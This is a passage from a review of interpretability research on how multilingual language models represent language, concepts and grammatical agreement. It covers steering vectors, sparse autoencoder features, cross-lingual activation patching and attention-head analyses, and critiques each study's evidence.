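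The researchers report that meaning survived, based on a similarity score between sentences, but their own examples are less convincing. Without an edit, Gemma continued "Artificial intelligence is important because" by saying that it can help to solve problems. After the edit, the Chinese continuation stayed close to that idea. The Spanish one explained that intelligence is something humans have and animals lack, and the French one said that society is going digital. Both are still on the topic, but they no longer make the original argument. Because an open-ended prompt has no single correct continuation, we can't tell whether the model preserved a particular meaning or just stayed on the subject.

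Removing features tests whether the model needs them. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, projected out the two features most specific to a language in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The models became much worse at predicting text in that language and only slightly worse in others. In some layers, removing two French features together damaged French more than the two separate removals combined, which suggests that one French feature can partly stand in for another. In Spanish and Japanese, the combined effect equaled the sum of the separate effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) steers with several of a language's features across several layers, because these features tend to be active together.

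The features also respond to context, not only to spelling. When Deng and colleagues placed a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature became more active on the noun and the feature for the noun's own language became less active. They then applied ordinary steering vectors only at tokens where features of the original language were active. This changed the language of a continuation more often than a plain vector did in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, although it acted on three layers and the plain vector on only one. They again measured only the language of the text.

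Given these successes, the low score for sparse autoencoders in *CLaS-Bench* needs an explanation. One suggestion in that study is that the autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly. But the researchers corrected for this in the usual way, which *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) sets out. They encode the activation $h$ as features $z$, add a language vector $v$ to the features, decode the result with the matrix $D$, and add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Leaving out a constant that cancels,

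$$h' = D(z + \alpha v) + (h - Dz) = h + \alpha D v$$

The reconstruction error disappears, leaving only the addition of a fixed vector, so imperfect reconstruction can't damage the text directly. It could still mean that the features capture a language poorly, especially if the autoencoder saw little of that language in training, as the study also suggests. Suitable autoencoders also existed for only five of the model's layers. *LangFIR* (2026) looks for language features using text in one language at a time, which should make it easier to cover languages with few translations.

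### Correct answers in the new language

Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, tested steering on tasks with correct answers. They asked three models to translate English sentences without naming the target language, and used a single autoencoder feature to steer the output towards it. On average, 92 per cent of the outputs were in the intended language.

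Steering scored much lower on translation quality than an ordinary prompt naming the language, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that most of the translations were correct. For Llama 3.1 translating into German, steering scored 18 and the prompt scored 38 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an output shares with a reference translation. The low scores reflect a failure to stop more than a loss of meaning. The steered model kept writing after the translation, sometimes adding another English sentence and sometimes a long string of repeated digits, and BLEU penalises the extra text.

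This experiment shows that a model can restate a sentence's content in a language chosen by an edit. But the prompt asked for a translation, so the model was already going to restate the sentence, and the feature only determined which language it used.

In their other experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 a passage and a question in English and wanted the answer in German, Spanish or Chinese. The prompt did not ask for a translation. They ran 100 questions per language and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were right.

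| Answer language | Method | In that language | Correct, among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Steering / prompt / both | 38% / 36% / 84% | 71% / 75% / 71% |
| Spanish | Steering / prompt / both | 80% / 29% / 95% | 55% / 62% / 67% |
| Chinese | Steering / prompt / both | 82% / 20% / 96% | 58% / 65% / 57% |

This is the best evidence among these studies that switching the language keeps the meaning. A steered model that only produced fluent Spanish on the right topic would seldom name the correct person or date from an English passage. Accuracy was 4 to 7 points lower with steering alone than with prompting, but that comparison uses few answers (only 20 for the Chinese prompt), and the model may have been more likely to switch language on some questions than on others.

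A model that follows an instruction to answer an English question in Spanish also provides evidence of sharing, because it must carry information from one language to the other. The steering result adds that a single direction can change the output language while leaving most of that information usable. It doesn't establish that the information has the same form in both languages, since later layers could translate it. Testing that requires moving a concept and a language separately between prompts.

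This study also conflicts with *CLaS-Bench* on which method works better. Zwirner and colleagues found that autoencoder features beat language neurons for every model and language, while *CLaS-Bench* found that neurons did better on average. On Chinese in Llama 3.1, neurons succeeded 1 per cent of the time in one study and 97 per cent in the other. The two studies used different procedures to choose neurons and different versions of the model. Zwirner and colleagues also picked the best feature for each language on the translation task itself, which biases the comparison towards features. Neither ranking is strong evidence that one method is better in general.

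### Language vectors in worked examples

A language vector can also affect how a model uses its prompt. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) gave models several worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. They computed the mean difference between the activations for translated examples and for the English originals, then added this vector to activations in the prompt, usually those of the examples, so that the model processed English examples as if they were closer to, say, Bengali.

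To test whether the particular language mattered, they repeated the experiment with other languages' vectors and with random vectors, all scaled to the same length. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on school mathematics problems in 12 languages.

| Vector added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.01% |
| Most distant language's | 62.10% |
| Random | 62.43% |
| Nearest language's | 63.59% |
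| The question's own language | 65.87% |

Using the language's own vector raised the score by 4.9 points, but a random vector raised it by 1.4, so nearly a third of the improvement had nothing to do with language. The rest depended on which language's vector was used. The nearest language's vector, such as Spanish for French questions, recovered about half of the gain, while the most distant language's vector did no better than a random one.

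These differences are small in absolute terms. The reported accuracies are consistent with 84 test questions per language, or about 1,000 in all, so a language's own vector beats its neighbour's by roughly 23 answers. The overall improvement is better supported, averaging 5.3 points across three repetitions with different examples (95 per cent confidence interval 3.0 to 7.8).

The vectors do not seem to carry mathematical content. In Qwen2.5-7B, vectors computed from a task about whether one sentence follows from another raised accuracy in mathematics from 73.6 to 77.0 per cent, slightly more than vectors computed from the mathematics problems did. In Llama, steering did about as well as having the model translate the English examples before answering (65.9 against 66.1 per cent). Two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways, so this result does not show that the vector translates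 the examples internally.

The worked reasoning stayed in English throughout, so the experiment measures how the model processes its prompt, not which language it writes in. It shows that language information affects how much English examples help with a question in another language. It provides less evidence about whether the edit preserved the examples' meaning, because the model might have solved many of the problems without them. Running the same questions without examples would show how much the model relied on them.

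## Can a concept be moved from one language's prompt to another's?

The concept behind a common noun can be moved between prompts in different languages. Researchers can copy the activation that a model computes for a German word into a prompt that asks for a French-to-Chinese translation, and get the Chinese translation of the German word. This *cross-lingual concept patching* is activation patching between two prompts that differ in both concept and languages, so the model's answer shows which of these the copied activation carried.

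### A worked example

Dumas and colleagues introduced the method with Llama 2 7B. Their donor prompt gives five German words with Italian translations and then ends with `Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "`, so the model should continue with *libro* ("book"). The recipient prompt does the same from French into Chinese and ends with `Français: "citron" - 中文: "`, which calls for 柠檬 ("lemon"). The researchers copied the activation at the final quotation mark, where the model is about to answer, from the donor run into the recipient run at one layer. Four answers are then possible:

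| Answer | Concept | Language | What the patch carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 柠檬 | Recipient's | Recipient's | Nothing that changed the answer |
| *limone* | Recipient's | Donor's | The output language without the concept |
| *libro* | Donor's | Donor's | Both, or simply the finished Italian word |
| 书 | Donor's | Recipient's | The concept without the output language |

Dumas and colleagues tried this on 200 prompt pairs. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, patches at layers 0 to 11 left the answer as 柠檬 (Chinese for "lemon"), patches at layers 12 to 16 mostly produced *limone* (Italian for "lemon"), and patches at later layers produced *libro* (Italian for "book").

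By layer 12, then, the activation at the quotation mark already encodes Italian as the output language, but it does not yet contain the concept. After the patch, the remaining layers get the concept from *citron* in the recipient's prompt and express it in Italian. From about layer 17, the activation also contains the concept "book".

The lack of any effect before layer 12 isn't evidence against sharing. The researchers also patched in activations from prompts whose examples mixed languages at random, so the model couldn't infer an output language. These activations did no harm up to layer 11 either, so the quotation mark probably carries nothing specific to the translation at that stage.

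The order is less clear in other models. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, *limone*-type answers were less common, which suggests that these models compute language and concept at overlapping layers. Dumas and colleagues also note that Constanza Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

### Language and content in whole sentences

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested sentences rather than words, mainly in the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B. They looked for sentences that the model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the activation at the end of the successful prompt (the donor) into the failing one. For comparison, they also used donors that had translated a different sentence, and the average activation over all the successful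 donors. If a donor with a different sentence works as well as one with the same sentence, the patch must be carrying something other than the sentence's content.

At layer 16, all these donors were about equally good at making the model switch to English. The donor with the right sentence did better only at layer 17, where it raised the output's overlap with the English reference translation by 36.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 31.8 points for a wrong sentence. When both prompts asked for the same language, so that only content could change, the right donor improved the translation by 1.8 points at layer 17, while a wrong one made it 2.4 points worse.

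Switches to languages other than English mostly began at layers 22 to 24 and were less reliable than switches to English. Patching changed up to 44 per cent of Khmer outputs to Chinese, but only 12 per cent of Norwegian Nynorsk outputs to Swedish. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with a default to English first, then content, then the specific language.

This complicates the earlier result, in which Italian became fixed before the concept. The two studies used different models and answers of different lengths, so both results could be right. A failed switch is also weak evidence that the language is not yet fixed, because Qian and Scherrer changed only one position at one layer, and later layers could still use the name of the intended language elsewhere in the prompt.

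They repeated the experiment with multiple-choice questions about a passage, which the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Patching from the correct run gave 22 per cent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17, while patching from a different question kept accuracy near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This confirms that something specific to the question starts to transfer at layer 17. Because the model answers with a letter from A to D, though, the patch could be carrying only that letter and not the passage's meaning.

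### Averaging a concept over several languages

None of the patches at the quotation mark produced 书, the donor's concept in the recipient's language. To produce it, Dumas and colleagues patched the word to be translated. They copied the activation at the last token of *Buch* to the last token of *citron*, at a chosen layer and all later ones. The model then gave 书 a high probability as long as the patch began no later than layer 15. After that layer, the model has already transferred the relevant information from the word to the quotation mark's position.

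This shows that the concept can move without the output language, but not that German and French share it, since the concept might still be tied to German. The averaging test described earlier addresses this possibility. When Dumas and colleagues replaced the German activation with an average over five prompts, which translated "book" from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, the probability of 书 went up.

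A small calculation shows why this is hard to explain if concepts are fully language-specific. Suppose each language's activation for "book" has a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. Averaging over five languages leaves the shared part at length 1. Each private part shrinks to 0.2, and together they have a length of

$$\sqrt{5 \times 0.2^2} \approx 0.45$$

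Averaging makes the shared part stand out more than twice as clearly. If there were no shared part, the average would contain only five private codes, each at a fifth of its normal strength. A procedure for translating German would then receive a faint German signal mixed with four others, and translation should get worse.

Averaging over five sets of examples for the same language pair did not help, so the benefit comes from combining languages, not merely from smoothing out differences between prompts. The researchers found the same improvement in models from Llama 2 70B to Aya 23 8B. They also patched averaged concepts into prompts that asked for a dictionary definition, and the resulting definitions matched reference definitions about as well as those from ordinary prompts, or better.

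The calculation assumed only partial sharing, though, and averaging still helped. The result is therefore strong evidence against fully separate concepts, but it doesn't establish that languages share concepts completely. The main experiment is also flawed because one donor prompt translated from Chinese and so contained 书, the word the model was supposed to write. Including that donor might have allowed some success even if the concepts were separate.

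### How shared concepts develop in training

*When Meanings Meet* tightened the test by excluding English and both of the recipient's languages from the donors. For a recipient prompt translating French into English, this left 42 language pairs to average over. The study also scored the whole word instead of the first token, since a model that begins with "organ" may go on to write "organizer". It used 398 nouns to test EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model for mainly European languages, at 26 checkpoints saved during training.

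For most language pairs, from early in training, the patched model produced the donor's concept in the recipient's language about as accurately as it translated the same concept without a patch, or more accurately. Matching unpatched accuracy is easy at first because the model still translates badly, but the result makes it unlikely that EuroLLM learned good separate concepts for each language and merged them only later. The results are easier to interpret when the output language is English or Russian than when it is Chinese, because the Chinese experiments included the closely related Cantonese among the donors.

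The study also used donor prompts that copied an English word, such as *curtain* to *curtain*. When the answer was in English, these prompts worked best at first, but for answers in Chinese or Russian they did no better than the averages from other languages, and sometimes worse.

Native speakers who read the outputs found that some of the apparent improvement came from choosing the intended sense of an ambiguous word or no longer copying the source word, rather than from better translation. The French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a patch, EuroLLM sometimes wrote "avocado" where the test expected "attorney". Patching in the averaged activation corrected this because the words for "lawyer" in the donor languages mostly don't have the second meaning. Patching also made the model translate the French *tour* as "tower" instead of copying it unchanged.

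Something similar could have contributed to the improvement Dumas and colleagues found, because a single German word may also be ambiguous. This doesn't undermine the case for sharing, since combining languages can only help pick out a sense if the model represents that sense similarly in all of them. But it makes a rise in accuracy a poor measure of how well the shared concept works.

Many of the remaining errors were near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt". Accuracy was lower for rare words, and for the least frequent nouns, patching into French–English and Spanish–English prompts caused more errors than it fixed. Another control used the same language pair for donor and recipient, so only the concept and the examples differed. Accuracy was at or below the unpatched level, which suggests that some of the recipient's original concept remains after patching.

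The training data affect how well a language connects to the shared concepts. In the last tenth of its training, EuroLLM received translations between many languages instead of mostly to and from English, and its accuracy improved, especially in languages with less text. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Vawda and colleagues, 2026) used concept patching to compare 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on different data. Placing a Japanese, Hindi or Bengali summary directly before the English document it described produced stronger alignment than including the same summaries as separate documents. Having the same content in both languages together may help.

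### Swapping the parts of an antonym question

Translation prompts explicitly ask the model to carry a meaning from one language to another. A test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku avoided this by asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers approximated the model's computation with interpretable features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder, and traced which ones led to the answer. They then replaced three groups of features separately:

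| Part replaced | Where | Replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation, "opposite" | Last token, middle layers | "Synonym" features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand, "small" | The word itself, early layers | "Hot" features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Last token, first few layers | Another language's features | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

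Features from an English prompt therefore changed the question the model answered in French and Chinese, but not the language of its answer. Both a noun and the operation "find the opposite" could be moved this way.

However, the answer changed only when the synonym features reached about four times their normal activation in all three languages, and the researchers raised them to six times. The similar thresholds are consistent with a shared mechanism, but activations so far outside the normal range are weaker evidence of how the model ordinarily works. Of 27 features in groups the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were among the influential ones in all three. The languages shared much but not all of the computation, and the detailed tests covered a single short question.

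### Separate attention heads

Each attention step consists of many *heads*, which read from other positions in parallel. If language and meaning are separate, different heads might carry them. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this on whole sentences by corrupting the examples in a translation prompt in two ways. In one version, the example translations were correct but in a mixture of wrong languages. In the other, they were in the right language but unrelated to the original sentences. The researchers then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output from intact prompts and checked whether the correct next word became more likely.

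Few heads mattered for language or meaning, and the two groups were mostly different. Of the heads in the top 5 per cent for either, only 13 per cent were in both groups. The researchers then gave Gemma 3 12B a sentence with no instruction and added the typical outputs of about 1 per cent of the heads from each group. The model translated the sentence roughly as well as when it was told to translate. Adding the outputs of only one group worked much worse.

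With 1 per cent of its language heads switched off, the model could no longer keep to the right language when translating out of English, and mixed several languages in one sentence. It still wrote in English when translating into English, but switching off the meaning heads badly damaged those translations.

The meaning heads' outputs also transferred between language pairs with little loss, except in directions involving Wolof, which the model handles poorly. These outputs are averages over many sentences, so they can't contain the meaning of any one of them. They instead represent the task of writing an equivalent sentence. Lasnier and colleagues therefore found that the task of translating is separate from the choice of language, but this doesn't show that individual concepts are also separate from language.

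Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, separated concept and language more directly in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. They showed it coloured shapes and asked questions such as "What shape is the green marker?" in English, German, French or Chinese. They then copied the outputs of some heads from a donor run, which had a different image and a different language. Copying 16 language heads made the model name the shape in its original image, but in the donor's language, in 95.3 per cent of cases, and it never named the donor's shape. Copying 32 other heads, which read the image, made it name the donor's shape in the language of the original question in 82.0 per cent of cases, and never changed the language. Copying random heads almost never had either effect.

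With 16 everyday objects instead of four shapes, the language heads still worked in 87.6 per cent of cases. The 32 image-reading heads moved the object in only 9.8 per cent, but a new search found 32 heads that did so in 86.1 per cent. Language and concept were therefore still separate, although the heads that carried the concept were partly different. In both tasks the concept came from a picture, so the model never had to extract it from a German or French word. This is good evidence that a model can choose the language separately from the concept, but weaker evidence on whether *Buch* and *livre* lead to the same concept.

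The experiment also shows why swapping and erasing can give different results. When Gandikota and colleagues set the 16 language heads to zero, nearly all German answers and 88 per cent of French ones turned into English, but no Chinese ones did. Replacing the same heads' output with their English average turned every Chinese answer into English. Chinese has a second route through other heads and late MLPs, and 90 per cent of Chinese answers became English only when the researchers also switched off 64 more heads. Erasure alone might have led them to conclude that the 16 heads had no role in Chinese.

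### Model size

The separation was much weaker in the smallest version of the model. Gandikota and colleagues found 16 language heads in each version and copied the heads' outputs from a run in another language. The table shows the results.

| Model size | Own shape, donor's language | Donor's word copied |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 23.7% | 55.7% |
| 4 billion | 93.0% | 2.6% |
| 8 billion | 95.3% | 0.0% |

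In the 2-billion-parameter model, the heads usually carried the donor's whole word, such as *cercle*, not just the instruction to answer in French. The model could do the task, since it answered 97.5 per cent of the questions correctly in the right language.

Almost all the change occurs between 2 and 4 billion parameters, so the figures do not show a steady trend. They also come from only one family of models. The number of heads may also affect the result. The smallest model has 448 heads and the largest of the three has 1,152, so 16 heads are 3.6 per cent of the smallest model's heads and 1.4 per cent of the largest's. A smaller set in the 2-billion-parameter model might have left out the heads that carry the word.

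Small models may still have shared concepts despite this result. Concept patching worked in EuroLLM, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, and Dumas and colleagues reported similar results for definitions in Gemma 2 2B. Those experiments patched the word to be translated, whereas Gandikota and colleagues copied heads at the positions where the model writes its answer. A small model could represent a concept separately from language when it reads a word, but combine the two earlier, or in the same heads, when it prepares the answer. Features in Claude 3.5 Haiku overlapped more across translations than those in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, which offers some independent support for an effect of size.

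### Common nouns and exact translations

Most of these experiments use concepts that should be the easiest to share. Dumas and colleagues took theirs from a list of 200 basic English words that can be shown in a picture, such as "book" and "lemon". *When Meanings Meet* added abstract and rarer nouns, but no verbs, adjectives or function words. Tests on nouns with close equivalents in every language can't show what happens when languages divide up meaning differently.

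The Spanish word *dedo* can mean either "finger" or "toe". A researcher could record its activation in a sentence about a hand and in another about a foot, then patch each activation into a prompt that translates a different word into English. If the model wrote "finger" for the first and "toe" for the second, the activation would contain a distinction that the Spanish word does not make. If it wrote "finger" both times, the concept would probably still be tied to the Spanish word, or the patch would have lost the context. Repeating the test with the Russian word *палец*, which also has both meanings, would show whether the result depends on Spanish.

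## Is grammatical agreement computed by the same parts in different languages?

Grammar is a harder test of sharing than common nouns, because languages differ in which distinctions they mark. In subject–verb agreement, the verb matches the subject's person (first, second or third) and number. English requires *is* after "The author near the senators" and *are* after "The authors near the senators", an example from Arora and colleagues. The two sentences form a *minimal pair*, meaning they differ only in the number of the subject, so nothing else can explain a difference in the verb. Each also has a clear right answer, unlike most open-ended replies. A model that copied the number of the nearest noun would write *are* both times.

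Some languages mark agreement on almost every verb form and others not at all, as the present tense of "speak" shows:

| Subject | English | Spanish | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | speak | hablo | talar |
| you (one person) | speak | hablas | talar |
| he or she | speaks | habla | talar |
| we | speak | hablamos | talar |
| you (several people) | speak | habláis | talar |
| they | speak | hablan | talar |

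If a multilingual model has parts that only compute agreement, they should matter for every form in the Spanish column, mainly for *speaks* in English, and not at all in Swedish.

### The same location or the same edit

Researchers have looked for shared parts in two ways. Some identify the neurons or attention heads that matter for agreement in each language separately, then compare them to measure *overlap of location*. Others find an edit that changes agreement in one language and apply it in another to measure *transfer of effect*. Papers describe both as evidence of shared mechanisms or circuits, but neither overlap nor transfer implies the other.

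Suppose one attention head writes the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural) in both English and Spanish, but uses direction $a$ for English and a perpendicular direction $b$ for Spanish. Disabling the head would damage agreement in both languages, but swapping the value along $a$ would not change Spanish verbs. If each language instead used a different head but both heads wrote number along the same direction, the swap would change verbs in both languages even though no single head mattered for both.

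| How the model writes number | Does the same head matter in both languages? | Does an English swap change Spanish verbs? |
|---|---|---|
| One head, one direction | Yes | Yes |
| One head, two perpendicular directions | Yes | No |
| Two heads, one direction | No | Yes |
| Two heads, two perpendicular directions | No | No |

### Neurons that matter in several languages

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, compared individual neurons in mBERT and in a small version of XGLM, a generative model from Facebook researchers. A neuron here is one coordinate of the activation at one layer. They gave the model a prompt with a singular subject, replaced one neuron's value with its value on the matching plural prompt, and measured the change in the model's preference between verb forms:

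$$\text{effect} = \frac{y_{\text{after}}}{y_{\text{before}}} - 1, \qquad y = \frac{p(\text{plural verb})}{p(\text{singular verb})}$$

If the replacement raises the ratio from 0.10 to 0.12, the neuron has an effect of 0.2.

Mueller and colleagues took the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each language and type of sentence. In XGLM, English and French shared more of these neurons than expected by chance for every combination of sentence types. In mBERT, most overlaps were not significant. They suggest that models that learn to predict text from left to right may represent sentence structure differently from models that learn to fill in blanks.

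The models differ less than this contrast suggests. Two random sets of 30 neurons would share at least one about 3.5 per cent of the time in XGLM, which has 25,600 neurons, and 8.6 per cent of the time in mBERT, which has 9,984. Even a single match would therefore be unusual in XGLM. The overlap between languages in XGLM was still far lower than the overlap between sentence types within one language. Mueller and colleagues conclude that most agreement neurons are specific to one language.

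Comparing neurons can also understate how much languages share. A direction for grammatical number may involve hundreds of neurons with similar weights, in which case small differences between languages would change which ones reach the top 30. English and French could then use nearly the same direction but have few top neurons in common.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) widened the comparison to 57 languages. They identified the 1 per cent of coordinates whose values differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For subject–verb agreement, languages with more similar syntax shared more of these coordinates.

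To find out whether the models use these coordinates, Kryvosheieva and colleagues also set them to zero and tested whether the models still preferred grammatical sentences. Across seven models and 67 English constructions, accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random coordinates. The drop ranged from less than 1 point in a DeepSeek model to 21 in Google's Gemma 3. The researchers ran this test only in English, so their 57-language comparison shows where a model responds to agreement, but not how it uses that information.

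### Attention heads in 29 languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on where models compute agreement. The study patched attention heads one at a time in six models from five families, including BLOOM, Llama and Qwen. Of the 29 languages studied, 24 change the verb in the contrasts tested. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish do not, and English does so only for the third person singular.

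In each prompt, the researchers explicitly requested a verb form in the language being tested. The English version was "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: He". In Spanish, they would store a head's output on the prompt ending in *él* ("he"), which calls for *habla*, and copy it into the run on the prompt ending in *yo* ("I"), which calls for *hablo*. If the head carries information about the subject, this should move the answer towards *habla*.

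They measured this movement in two ways. Both use *logits*, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. *Target-logit recovery* is the average increase in the logit of the form that fits the stored prompt:

$$M_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L_i^{\text{patched}} - L_i^{\text{unpatched}}\right)$$

*Minimal-pair recovery* compares the two competing endings. Let $\Delta$ be the average logit of the ending that fits the stored prompt minus that of its rival. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

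$$M_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{unpatched}}}{\Delta_{\text{stored}} - \Delta_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

Suppose the logit of *-a* is 4 higher than that of *-o* after *él* and 3 lower after *yo*. If patching one head reduces the latter gap to 1.6, minimal-pair recovery is $(-1.6+3)/(4+3)$, or 0.2. A patch that raised both logits by 1 would score 1 on target-logit recovery but 0 on minimal-pair recovery, because it would not help the model choose between the endings. Minimal-pair recovery is therefore the better measure of agreement, but it is undefined in Swedish, where both prompts call for *talar*. Comparisons with non-conjugating languages therefore have to use target-logit recovery.

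Each language has a grid of scores, one per head. The researchers ignored the signs and correlated the grids of different languages within the same model. Among conjugating languages, the average correlation for minimal-pair recovery was 0.59, ranging from 0.50 for the contrast between "they" and "we" to 0.69 for the contrast between "you" and "I". The sharing is partial, since a correlation of 0.59 means that one language's grid accounts for only about a third of the variation in another's. Ignoring the signs may also overstate the overlap, because a head that promotes the right form in one language and suppresses it in another counts as a match.

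On target-logit recovery, conjugating languages resembled one another less closely, but still much more than they resembled Chinese or the Scandinavian languages. In all six models, the English grid was more like those of conjugating languages when the contrast involved *he speaks* than when it involved only forms such as *I speak* and *you speak*. This is good evidence that the overlap has to do with agreement, because the language and the prompt's wording stay the same.

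Another possible explanation is noise. When both prompts call for *speak*, patching has little to restore, so the scores may be small and mostly noise, which would lower their correlation with any other language's scores. The low similarity among the non-conjugating languages would also fit this explanation. Splitting each language's prompts in half and correlating the two resulting grids would show how high a correlation the data allow.

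They also examined what the important heads attend to when the model chooses the ending. In conjugating languages, these heads gave the pronoun about 29 per cent of their attention, compared with 18 per cent in non-conjugating languages. When a head ranked among the top 20 in two languages, it divided its attention in much the same way in both, with an average similarity of 0.93. But this comparison uses only three numbers per head, the shares for the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. Even the average profiles of conjugating and non-conjugating languages, which the study treats as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity between unrelated heads would be a more useful baseline.

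The patches always came from another prompt in the same language, so the study shows that the same heads tend to matter across languages, but not that they encode the subject the same way in each language. The prompts also had the model recite a conjugation, which may use different heads from writing an ordinary sentence.

### An English number direction in Spanish sentences

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied both where Gemma 2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, computes agreement and what effect those parts have. In English, they used patching to trace the subject's number from the noun to the position just before the verb, mainly through attention at layer 13, where head 7 mattered most. This head's outputs for singular and plural subjects separated along a single direction, and neurons in later steps responded to this signal.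 One neuron promoted *are* and *were* when the signal indicated a plural, and *is*, *has* and *was* when it indicated a singular.

The same head mattered most in Spanish as in English. To test whether it also carried the same signal in both languages, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the main direction of variation in the head's English outputs and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects. On average, the model then scored the plural verb higher than the singular one. Subtracting the direction on sentences with plural subjects made the singular verb score higher.

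In one example, the edit replaced the singular forms *era*, *es* and *fue* with the plural forms *son* and *eran* among the model's ten most likely next words. Common words such as *de* and *en* stayed near the top of the list. The edit therefore changed number without making the model write English or disrupting its other predictions. The study does not compare this edit with one of the same length in a random direction, but a random edit would be unlikely to produce such a specific change.

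The later neurons were only partly the same in the two languages. When the subject was plural, one neuron in layer 17 promoted plural verb forms from several languages other than English, such as French *ont* and Italian *avevano*. That layer also contributed more to the choice of verb in Spanish than in English. Gemma 2B thus seems to encode number once for both languages and then use some additional neurons to produce non-English verb forms.

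Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar head in each of Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the Spanish preference after plural subjects but only weakened it after singular ones. Their evidence covers two related languages and one family of models, and the edits went only from English to Spanish.

### Shared features for number, gender and tense

Brinkmann and colleagues studied 23 languages, but mostly measured effects on probes. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. For each language and grammatical property, they found the 32 features that most influenced a probe for that property. Languages shared up to half of these features, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

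To test how much the probes depended on shared features, the researchers removed every feature that ranked highly in at least two languages. In Llama 3, average probe accuracy fell to 61 per cent, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 per cent, so a small number of features accounted for most of the drop. The test measured only the probes' accuracy, so it doesn't show whether removing these features changes the verbs that Llama writes.

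Another experiment did change the model's output. While Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish, the researchers set a single shared feature for number, gender or tense to a multiple of its highest normal value. They then ran the finished translation through the unedited model and used probes to check whether the property had changed. Changing one feature was often enough to turn, for example, a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, and other grammatical properties seldom changed. It was not enough for some properties. The researchers also had to tune the strength separately for each property and language, and strong settings sometimes produced degenerate text.

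The translation results are evidence that one edit can work in several languages, and they cover more than agreement. But the autoencoders were trained mostly on English text, and may have had too little Turkish to learn features specific to it, which would make the sharing look more complete than it is. They still captured other languages reasonably well. Replacing Llama's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions preserved 93 per cent of its predictive performance in English and 85 per cent in Turkish, relative to deleting the activations.

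### Swapping grammatical directions across fifteen languages

Boguraev and colleagues (2026) made the broadest direct test of transfer. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a single direction at each layer and position, and studied three constructions in four small generative models:

- **Verb number**, in 12 languages. "The man near the cabinet" calls for *is*, and "The men near the cabinet" for *are*.
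- **Pronoun gender**, in 13 languages: *he* after "James lied because", *she* after "Mary lied because".
- **Missing objects**, in 7 languages. "I know that she saw" still needs an object, so *the* can follow. In "I know what she saw" the object is already *what*, so the sentence can end.

No language set includes all fifteen, because some languages lack the relevant distinction. Chinese verbs, for instance, do not agree in number. The models were at least 90 per cent accurate in 115 of 128 combinations of model, language and construction.

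For each language, the researchers learned a direction from pairs of sentences and tested it on 100 new pairs in the same language and in every other language. They scored the swaps with the log odds-ratio from *CausalGym*, where 0 means no effect, and took the best layer at each position. Swaps worked at the subject in early layers and at the last word before the verb in later layers. Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced the same movement of information in Gemma.

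As controls, the researchers applied each direction to the other two constructions and to a choice between unrelated words, such as *dog* and *give*. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than both controls for every construction, in every model and at every position they tested.

In *CausalGym*, Arora and colleagues trained new directions on the unrelated words, whereas Boguraev and colleagues reused directions trained on real grammar. The control used by Boguraev and colleagues therefore rules out a general disturbance of the output, but DAS could still have learned an artificial way to produce the right words. This is less likely for an English direction that transfers to Italian, because its training never rewarded a change in Italian words.

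### Grammar or word translation

Because the sentences in different languages were close translations of one another, the swap might transfer between languages even if the direction learned from *is* and *are* doesn't represent number in general. The direction might only promote *are* and its translations, such as Italian *sono*, because the model's vocabulary aligns words with the same meaning.

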